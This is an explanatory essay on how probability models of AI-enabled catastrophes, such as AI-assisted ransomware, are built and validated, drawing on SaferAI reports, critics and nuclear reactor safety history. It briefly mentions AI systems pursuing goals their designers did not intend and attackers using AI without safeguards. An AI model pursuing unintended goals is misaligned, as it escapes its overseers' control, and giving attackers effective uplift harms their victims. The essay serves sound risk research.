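# Testing probability models of AI catastrophes that have never happened

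## What these models are and why they cannot be tested in the usual way

A risk model describes step by step how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step and a total computed from them. Insurers use risk models for floods, and nuclear engineers use them for reactor accidents. In the past few years, some researchers have begun to build them for harms that people could cause with the help of AI, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid or an engineered epidemic. (AI systems are also called "models", but "risk model" here always means the calculation.) No catastrophe of this kind has happened, which makes it hard to tell a good risk model from a bad one.

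The simplest version multiplies how often someone makes an attempt, the probability that every step of the attempt succeeds, and the size of the harm if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group every two years tries to release an engineered pathogen, that each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and that a success kills 10,000 people. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%, and the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. In practice, almost every year would have no deaths, and roughly one in a hundred would have 10,000.

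Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the same product. For deliberate misuse, they split the first term into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could raise the two separately, by tempting more people to try and by letting each of them work faster.

### A worked case: ransomware against a mid-sized company

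This method has been tried most extensively on cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report that the research organisation SaferAI led and published in December, presents nine risk models. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, who redirects a company's invoices through phishing emails, through ransomware gangs and saboteurs of critical infrastructure, to state hackers engaged in espionage. All nine models measure harm in dollars of economic damage per year.

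Every one of them begins with a baseline, the estimated risk if attackers had no useful AI. The report sets out one baseline in full, for criminal groups of about ten people that break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand money. The estimates look like this:

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
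| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3m | $0.65m | $1.5m |

The remaining factor, the probability that an attempt succeeds, comes from a list of steps. Murray and colleagues take these from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. They drop three tactics that are optional in this scenario or that would count the same obstacle twice, and treat two preparatory ones as certain to succeed. That leaves nine steps, from getting into the network (60%) and running malicious code there (50%) to stealing the data (85%) and encrypting the systems (80%). Each percentage is conditional: it is the chance of completing a step for an attacker who has completed the one before. Multiplied together they give

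0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064,

so about one attempt in sixteen succeeds. The whole baseline is then 10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × roughly $0.8m, or about $102m a year.

Some of these inputs are weakly supported. The figure of ten groups starts from a guess that there are 700 criminal "affiliates" (gangs that rent ransomware from larger operators). The authors assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups of the right skill, that 40% of those target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by exploiting a software flaw. The percentages come from industry surveys that disagree with one another, sometimes widely. Even so, this is the easy part of the exercise, because ransomware is a common crime and a whole industry counts it.

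### From the baseline to the effect of AI

Uplift is the increase over the baseline that AI assistance causes, whether in one step or in the total. Because there is hardly any direct data on uplift, Murray and colleagues use an intermediate indicator, something that can be measured before any catastrophe and that the risk model links to harm. Their indicator is an AI system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles of the kind set in competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and pick five from each.

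The link from score to harm comes from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. Experts estimate the value of each factor on the assumption that a given task is the hardest an AI system can solve and that attackers have full use of that system. For every combination of factor and task, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers in a workshop and estimate again. The ransomware case has ten factors and five tasks for each, so each expert gives 50 sets of answers per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

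Nine people could do this for one risk model but not for nine. For the rest, the authors turned to LLM estimators, large language models prompted to give the estimates that a human expert would otherwise give. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 under five invented professional personas, and had one specialist look through the results for implausible values. (On the ransomware case, where both kinds of estimate exist, the humans put the increase in total risk much higher, in places by more than a factor of ten.)

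The last step is to combine the estimates, which are ranges rather than single numbers. Multiplying all the low ends of the ransomware baseline gives about $29,000 a year, and multiplying all the high ends gives about $16 billion. Neither figure is much use, because each would require every estimate to be off in the same direction at once. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing values at random. In each round, a program picks a value for each factor, with plausible values coming up more often than extreme ones, then multiplies them and records the result. After many rounds, the results form a distribution with an average and a spread. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in a round from the same expert, so that an expert's pessimism about several factors carries through to the result.

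The averages can differ a good deal from the plain product above. For quantities such as the number of groups, the fitted curve has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If the number of groups had outer limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the mean would be 13.5, because the range extends further above 10 than below it.

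The simulations give a total for each scenario at the baseline, at the level of the best AI systems of October 2025, and at the level of a hypothetical system that solves every task in both benchmarks. At the October 2025 level, risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, partly because the authors kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and leave out any new defences that victims might adopt. The estimates therefore depend on conditions that will never fully hold, so a year with lower losses would not by itself refute them.

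### Who wants the numbers

Researchers produce these estimates, which they do not yet want anyone to use for decisions, largely because of how AI companies now decide what is too dangerous to release. Under the safety policies that the leading developers have published, a company applies certain safeguards if tests show that a system has reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk. A company that follows such a rule has not measured how likely or how bad the harm is, so it cannot say how far its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

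Other industries set limits on risk itself. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. With risk models, an AI developer or regulator could in principle set a similar threshold. The aim is to be able to say, for example, that if a system scores above X on a given benchmark, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. Murray and colleagues add that a number is easier to correct than a word like "significantly". If a risk model implies that damage will rise tenfold and recorded losses do not change, someone will notice the discrepancy.

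Governments have started to ask for assessments too, mostly without saying how to do them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reviews the main texts. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories carry out both systemic risk modelling and systemic risk estimation. The provision on modelling, Measure 3.3, applies to providers of the most advanced systems. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among specialists on what the state of the art is. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed commitments that also involve risk assessment. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier systems to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could plausibly contribute to an event with more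 than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms.

The Californian definition covers single events above a certain size, whereas the SaferAI risk models estimate an average yearly loss, with a spread that reflects how unsure the estimators are about that average. An average of $1 billion a year could come from thousands of ransomware attacks that cost under a million dollars each, or from a 1% chance of one attack that costs $100 billion, and only the second case involves a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare extreme cases contribute much of the expected harm, and that people are bad at estimating such tails by intuition. They suggest modelling the extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability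 that harm exceeds a given amount.

### Verification, validation and calibration

People who ask whether a risk model is "right" may mean any of three things, and it is easy to offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

Verification means checking that a calculation does what its authors intended, which anyone with the inputs can do. In the ransomware case, for example, the nine step probabilities do multiply to 6.4%. But the estimate of 200 attempts per year relies partly on a different success rate. It is a compromise between 150, which the authors derive from how much work ten people can do, and two higher figures, 350 and 400, which they derive from how many attacks succeed. Both higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the 6.4% calculated later in the same risk model, they would be roughly 550 and 625. The authors gave most weight to the 150, so this slip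 probably has a limited effect on the result.

Validating a risk model means gathering evidence that it describes the world well enough for a stated use. This is a larger job than checking the arithmetic, which can be correct even when the model is wrong about the world. The use matters because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the same model may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A total that is off by a factor of five is acceptable for deciding which safeguard to fund first, as long as the ranking of safeguards holds, but not for enforcing a legal threshold.

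The ransomware baseline is a small example of validation. Its figures imply that a group takes about $2.1m a year in ransoms, or some $20m for all ten groups. Murray and colleagues scale this up to the roughly 3,000 people they believe are in the trade and get about $600m. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813m. This comparison counts as validation because the Chainalysis figure comes from outside the calculation, but it is weak. The 3,000 is itself a guess that shares its origins with the figure of ten groups, and a total can come out right because two errors cancel. The comparison also provides no evidence about the effect of AI, which the model is meant to estimate, because it tests only the baseline.

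Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events called 10% likely should happen. One can check a weather forecaster's calibration within months because each day brings a new forecast and outcome. Checking it for rare events requires a very large number of forecasts. If a forecaster correctly assigns a 1% probability to each of 100 independent events, there is still a 37% chance that none of them occurs. Seeing none would therefore not reliably distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from one who overstates the risk. A risk model of AI catastrophe typically produces only one such probability, or a handful.

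### What quiet years can teach

Analysts usually validate a risk model with a retrospective check, also called backtesting, which compares the model's predictions with what was later recorded. Flood insurers, for example, can compare their estimates with flood records. In principle, one could check the ransomware baseline the same way, since it implies a countable 128 successful attacks of one particular type per year. But the records are incomplete. Attackers rarely publish anything about their failures, victims hide breaches to protect their reputations, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not note whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect the no-AI baseline to become harder to observe as well, because criminals are working AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see.

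Catastrophes pose a different difficulty because the record clearly contains none. Waiting would eventually add some, but the risk model is meant to help people avoid them.

Perhaps, then, the absence of catastrophes is itself a kind of evidence? It is, and one can work out how much. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, and assume for the moment that it stays the same and that the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with those quiet years, set this chance equal to 5%:

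(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound is p ≈ 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After ten quiet years, the bound is about 30% a year (26% without the approximation). Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 quiet years, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as a partial exception to the general lack of data, because the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But a bound based only on recent years is very loose.

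Ten years without a catastrophe provide little evidence for choosing between two rival estimates of its probability. Suppose one risk model gives a yearly probability of 1 in 100 and another gives 1 in 1,000, a tenfold difference that could easily decide whether a company releases a system. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 under the first model and 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990 under the second, a ratio of 1.09. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally credible should give the lower one a credence of 52% after those ten years. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by a factor of ten, whereas a single catastrophe would favour the higher one by that factor in the year it happened.

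Very high estimates are easier to test. Ten years without a catastrophe favour an annual probability of 1 in 100 over 1 in 10 by a factor of 2.6, and 24 years favour it by a factor of about ten. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe every year will therefore begin to look wrong within a working lifetime. Quiet years provide almost no evidence for choosing between estimates below about 1 in 100, even though a disaster would still be intolerable in that range and disagreements there still matter for policy.

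All this assumes that p stays the same, which is plainly false for AI. In May 2024, according to Murray and colleagues, the AI system GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Attackers and defenders also change their methods from month to month. An aircraft manufacturer can add up the flight hours of thousands of near-identical planes flying at the same time. Each year of AI, however, is a single trial of a set of systems that will be out of date before the next trial is over.

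If the probability differs from year to year, quiet years limit only the sum of the yearly probabilities, to about 3. Ten quiet years are therefore compatible with negligible risk in the first nine, when the available AI was too weak to help anyone, and severe risk in the tenth. Anyone who believes that only the latest generation of systems is dangerous has one relevant year of data. The rule of three is inaccurate for n = 1, but the exact formula, 1 − p = 0.05, gives an upper bound of 95% on the yearly probability of catastrophe.

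## Three views on whether such a model can be trusted

Years without a catastrophe provide too little evidence to choose between risk models whose estimates differ tenfold, so people who defend or reject these models have to argue on other grounds. Researchers who build the models propose testing them one part at a time. Some critics answer that nobody has a basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe. Engineers who assess reactors and spacecraft instead ask whether a risk assessment improves the decisions people make with it.

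### Testing the parts

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom build risk models themselves, concede to the critics that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes. They say a risk model should give decision-makers enough information for a reasonable choice under uncertainty, which is a more modest aim than accurate prediction. The experts at their workshop did not settle how much validation is enough for this, and Jackson and colleagues warn that without an agreed standard, researchers may combine assorted methods and data into risk models "of dubious value".

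One of their main proposals is partial validation, which means testing some of a risk model's steps or inputs when nobody can test the whole model. Suppose experts estimate that an AI system would raise a novice's chance of breaking into a company network from 20% to 30%. Researchers could recruit novices, give a random half of them access to the system, set everyone the same exercise and compare the two groups' success rates. AI developers already run trials of this kind. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the experts' estimate before using that result in the risk model. Once modellers have adjusted an estimate to fit a trial, its agreement with that trial is no longer evidence that the estimate is accurate. Murray and colleagues hope to go further by registering their predictions before such trials begin.

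Both groups also defend using explicit numbers, partly because a number is easier to refute than a word like "significantly". Murray and colleagues say that specialists who read a published figure can say exactly where they disagree with it. Readers can see the mismatched success rates in the ransomware case only because the authors printed both numbers.

Their methodology paper also describes a small experiment on this point. They sent one of their cybersecurity reviewers twelve probabilities to assess, having falsified three of them along with the written reasons for those three. He objected to all three. One reviewer and three planted errors are weak evidence about reviewers in general. The result does suggest that a specialist can notice a number that departs from what the field believes, though he would miss an error that the whole field shares.

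The best reply to partial validation is that sound parts can add up to an unsound whole. Murray and colleagues acknowledge one way in which this could happen. More criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but their calculation does not model how the number of groups depends on the probability of success. Suppose AI doubles the success rate, and the prospect of easy money then triples the number of groups. The total rises sixfold. A trial that correctly measured the doubling would not reveal the rest. (The experts do estimate the effect of AI on the number of groups, but as a separate question.)

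Splitting an attack into steps can also leave out some of the ways it could happen. Experts asked for the chance that a state hacker gets into a network by any means can draw on everything they know about how such break-ins happen. Murray and colleagues point out that experts will miss some routes if they judge one specified route at a time.

Some parts of such a model are easier to test than others. Researchers can run a trial on whether novices break into a network, but hardly on how many people decide to become extortionists. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about the probabilities of individual steps. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but it still means that partial validation is easiest for the factors that experts disagree about least.

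### The case against giving any probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. They start from the political principle that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI systems, and that a probability without supporting evidence is not enough. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster could try to satisfy a sceptic in three ways, and none of them works for AI extinction.

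One way to justify a probability estimate is induction, or reasoning from past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. Before 2015, a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction through AI, proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what the forecasters are most unsure about.

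Deduction, their second route, requires a theory good enough to replace past cases. They accept that this is possible for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. These estimates rest on physics, whereas the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

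That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor examine a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which specialists and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of that group gave figures too close to zero to tell apart from it on a graph. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models.

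Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the forecasters with the best track record can't be trusted on such catastrophes, and they support this with a calculation. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with a second who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second overstates every rarer risk, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If ε is the second forecaster's minimum, here 0.01, the two differ on only a fraction ε of the events. On those events, the second scores worse by only about ε on average, so the average gap over all events is of the order of ε². Luck makes an average over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N), so the gap stands out only when N is of the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts.

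The result assumes that the two people forecast different events, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 10/ε², or about 100,000 forecasts. The error is therefore detectable in principle, contrary to their claim, but not in practice, because nobody will collect that many forecasts of catastrophes either.

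They add that even a forecaster with a credible model has to allow for the possibility that it is wrong, and no model can supply the probability of its own failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk model puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it has missed an important route and the true probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from a guess about the model's quality, and careful work on the model's steps would not change them.

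Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, responds to the essay from a legal perspective. He argues that although extinction through AI may be unprecedented as a whole, its components have precedents. AI systems already outperform people at chess and many other tasks, they sometimes pursue goals their designers did not intend, and more capable species have driven less capable ones extinct. One can estimate a probability for each component from such cases and multiply the probabilities, as builders of risk models do. This makes each question narrower, but someone still has to judge how relevant a chess program is to a general superintelligence, so the reference class problem recurs at every step.

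Tokson also argues that governments have never waited for exact figures. They have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification while the risks were uncertain. When a new technology poses a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, he favours a "maximin" rule, under which policymakers choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks governments should leave AI alone because the risk is uncertain, but it does not make the estimates more trustworthy. A government that follows maximin needs to know only that the risk is more than trivial, so it has little use for a model that distinguishes 1% from 0.1%.

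The uncertainty also weakens some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions. They think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented beneath the essay, it is hard to see how they can know this if the risk is as difficult to estimate as they say.

### How far the argument reaches cyberattacks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using forecasts of human extinction from AI in public policy. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they think companies may find them helpful. They also approve of forecasting milestones, such as when AI systems will reach a given benchmark score, because these events are frequent enough for forecasters to build up a track record. A risk model of ransomware differs from an estimate of the probability of human extinction, and their three objections apply to some parts of the ransomware model more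 than others.

These objections are weakest against the baseline. Criminals carry out ransomware attacks every week, so there is an obvious reference class. The data are much worse than a car insurer's, though. The insurer might be off by 20%, while the estimated number of criminal groups ranges from 1 to 40. That is a reason to distrust the figure, but the remedy is better counting, which requires no new theory.

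The estimates of uplift are more open to criticism. Murray and colleagues had few past cases to reason from and no theory connecting a benchmark score to a crime, so they asked nine specialists. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's classification, the specialists' estimates are subjective probabilities, and multiplying them and using them in simulations does not change that. Unlike a forecast of extinction, however, many of them can be checked within a few years. For example, one of the models predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to see.

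The objections are strongest where the event would be a catastrophe. Analysts could extrapolate from thousands of small cyberattacks to a rare enormous one, as astronomers do with asteroids, only if they assumed that the same process produces both. Large and small asteroids obey the same physics, but a state that sabotages a power grid has different aims and means from a gang that extorts a mid-sized company, and both will change their methods in response to defences. For an engineered epidemic, analysts don't even have thousands of small cases. Success in modelling ransomware would therefore show that the method can work on a frequent crime, but it would be much weaker evidence that the method works on the events the new laws mainly address.

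### Models of open systems

A more general objection would apply even if data were plentiful. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true. They were thinking of models such as the computer models of groundwater that officials were using to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada would be safe.

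They write that proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics in which every term has a fixed meaning. Every other system is open to influences that the model leaves out. They give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, and a visitor finds the house empty. The statement looks false until the visitor learns of a death in the family. The speaker had described their intentions honestly but could not list everything that might interfere.

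When a model's predictions don't match events, something is therefore wrong, but it is often unclear what. This complicates the test that Murray and colleagues propose. If a predicted rise in damage doesn't happen, the estimate of uplift may have been too high, or safeguards and new defences that the risk model leaves out may have kept losses down. Murray and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that AI capabilities and the number of attacks are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a change in one to the other.

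A match is hard to interpret too, because models that give the same result can predict different effects from AI. In the ransomware baseline, attackers have a 60% chance of getting into the network and an 80% chance of encrypting the systems at the end. A rival model that swaps these two numbers and changes nothing else gives the same overall success rate, 6.4%, and the same yearly damage, so no record of past losses could distinguish the two. If AI made getting in certain, the success rate would rise to 10.7% in the original model but only 8.0% in the rival.

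Oreskes and colleagues still think that observations that agree with a model "confirm" it, meaning that they make it more probable without proving it. A larger and more varied set of observations confirms it more strongly. They want modellers to describe the fit as excellent, good, fair or poor, and to drop words that imply the model has passed a test. They therefore accept validation in the modest sense, relative to a stated use, but under another name. Rykiel (1996) noticed similar confusion over the term among ecologists. Some called validation essential, others called it impossible, and a third group held that a model can only be invalidated.

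Every model of nature or society describes an open system, so the argument cannot show that models of AI catastrophe are worse than the flood models insurers use. The difference is that many observations confirm flood models and almost none confirm models of AI catastrophe.

One of their warnings applies directly here. A small error in the inputs may make no visible difference over the period covered by the records, but a large difference when someone projects the model further ahead. This is a worry for any risk model that researchers fit to one year's AI systems and then extend to much more capable ones.

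When a groundwater model fails to match new data, modellers usually adjust it until it does. Oreskes and colleagues also warn about this practice, and call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Builders of AI risk models will have to revise them with every new generation of systems, so they will have many opportunities to do the same. Publishing predictions in advance, as Murray and colleagues intend to do for trials, partly protects against this.

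### Judging a risk model by the decision it serves

Apostolakis, an MIT professor who advised the US nuclear regulator on reactor safety, thinks that a risk assessment should be judged by its effect on decisions, and that critics are wrong to focus on whether its final number is right (*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, 2003). Analysts carry out an assessment to learn how a system can fail and which failures deserve attention first. He says that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probability gets lower.

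He gives an example from the space shuttle. Engineers using a traditional method had listed 313 ways its auxiliary power units could cause trouble and classed 106 of these as critical. A quantitative assessment then found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or the vehicle. Two of the 20 were not among the 106. This finding does not depend on the absolute numbers, because the same 20 scenarios would still have made up 99% of the total if every probability had been ten times too high.

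In another case, analysts studied a plant for burning chemical weapons while it was still under construction. They found that the largest risk to workers came from vapour that could collect and ignite in an airlock in front of a furnace. The builders added a vent, and the operators limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

Apostolakis insists that such decisions are "risk-informed" and never "risk-based", meaning the assessment is one consideration among several. Traditional requirements, such as backup systems and wide safety margins, stay largely in force. US nuclear regulators had their first large risk assessment in 1975 but didn't issue guidance on using such results when changing a plant's requirements until 1998. Apostolakis also wants independent experts to review an assessment before anyone acts on it.

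By this standard, a risk model can be good enough for choosing between safeguards but unfit for enforcing a limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a risk model puts the yearly damage from an AI system at $400m, and that the law forbids systems that cause more than $1 billion. The developer can afford one of two safeguards. Safeguard A halves the number of attacks, saving $200m, while safeguard B cuts their chance of success by a quarter, saving $100m. If the true damage per attack is five times the estimate, the total is $2 billion, A saves $1 billion and B saves $500m. The developer who used the model to choose A still chose correctly, but a regulator who used it to approve the system made a serious mistake, because without a safeguard the system causes twice the damage the law allows.

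The error leaves the ranking unchanged here only because it affects both safeguards equally. If the criminals A would stop can switch to another company's AI, A may save almost nothing, and B is the better choice. The developer also can't decide whether to buy a safeguard from a correct ranking alone. If A costs $300m, it is well worth buying under the corrected estimate but not under the original one.

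Jackson and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They suggest that setting or enforcing a limit may need conservative assumptions and a worst-case estimate, while a rough or low estimate may be enough to set priorities. They consider it a good sign if two risk models rank three safeguards in the same order, even when their totals are far apart. They also point out that modellers can cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many current methods may give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it stays below one. With the SaferAI models, even a finding that a system exceeds a limit is uncertain. They omit many scenarios, which lowers the estimate, but they also assume no working safeguards and no new defences, which raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

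Apostolakis's defence depends on people being able to tell a good assessment from a bad one. Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, calls that a black art in itself. Independent review helps only if the reviewers have this skill, and AI risk modelling is so young that people have had little opportunity to acquire it or to find out who has it.

It is also hard to establish that a decision was good. Engineers could examine the airlock's design and see that vapour might collect there. But when an AI developer withholds a system because of a risk model and no catastrophe follows, the decision may have prevented a disaster or may have been unnecessary. Without outcomes, the decision is as hard to evaluate as the risk model.

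Apostolakis himself set limits on what analysts should quantify. He praised his colleagues for not rushing to use methods that treat software as a black box and assign it a failure rate based on doubtful assumptions. He preferred extensive testing and using several different programs for the same task. He also noted that assessments do not capture what people do during an accident, whether they make it worse or improvise a rescue. Risk models of AI misuse describe opaque software in the hands of inventive people, so his success with reactors and incinerators gives them only limited support. A decision that is merely risk-informed also needs established safety requirements to fall back on, and AI developers have hardly begun to accumulate these.

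### The factual questions behind the disagreement

None of these writers believes that anyone can prove a risk model of AI catastrophe correct. They differ in how much they expect from the available evidence, and much of that comes down to questions of fact:

- Did earlier risk models of rare disasters come close to what later happened? If they were far off but still led engineers to real weaknesses, that would favour Apostolakis's standard over any use of the totals.
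- Do near-misses reveal how often an attempt that gets partway goes on to succeed? A good record of them would supply some of the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing.
- Do estimates for single steps hold up in trials, and are the people or language models that produce them reliable? Partial validation depends on this.
- Does the misuse of AI that investigators have already observed look like what the risk models describe?
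- When separate teams model the same danger, do they reach similar totals, or at least the same ranking of safeguards? And if they agree, is it because they are right or because they share assumptions?
- How much do the results change when someone alters the inputs or the structure? A ranking that survives such changes could be useful even if the total does not.
- Do people who receive these numbers treat them as one consideration among several, as Apostolakis requires, or as established facts?

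## How earlier models of rare disasters compared with what happened

Before the core of any water-cooled power reactor had melted, engineers estimated how often this would happen. Several have melted since, so nuclear power is the best place to look for a risk model built before the disaster it covers.

The first estimates of the probability of a severe reactor accident were crude. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, US officials polled experts in 1957 about a worst-case accident and arrived at roughly one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). They admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that General Electric reached the same number in 1966. It multiplied the failure probabilities of three major subsystems, each one in a hundred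 per year, which is correct only if the subsystems fail independently.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale risk model of a reactor was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers call WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. Commercial reactors of the relevant designs had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting, so the team had no meltdowns to study and instead analysed the designs of two plants. They used event trees to trace an initial failure forwards through the plant's defences, much as the ransomware model traces an attack through its nine steps. They used fault trees to work backwards from a failed safety system to the broken valves and human mistakes that could have caused it. According to an NRC history, realistic odds required good data and engineers who could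 imagine every important sequence of events, "a tall order for an accident that had never happened before".

The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty range from one per 4,000 to one per 100,000. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team expected most melts to harm nobody outside the plant. It put the yearly chance that one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

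Rasmussen's team validated what it could. Its failure rates for individual safety systems closely matched the records wherever records existed, which is partial validation in the sense used here. The team also noted that commercial and naval reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, and inferred that such accidents happen less than once per 1,000 reactor-years. (The rule of three gives a slightly weaker bound, about 1 in 670.) The published figure was 20 times lower than the team's bound. That difference came mostly from the model, with some support from the general observation that large accidents are rarer than small ones.

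Three years later, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the factor of five was too small, but had no time to work out a better one. An interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis if this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were, and he agreed.

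Lewis and colleagues objected, for example, to how the team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert to stop a reactor, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures have a cause that disables every rod, it is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. Nothing known about control rods favoured either average, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

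They preferred to check the estimate against a recorded failure. During a test, engineers had found the shutdown system of a US-designed reactor in Germany out of order, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system is unavailable for (1/659) × (2/52), or about 0.006%, of the time. This figure, based on a single event, is four or five times the study's estimate.

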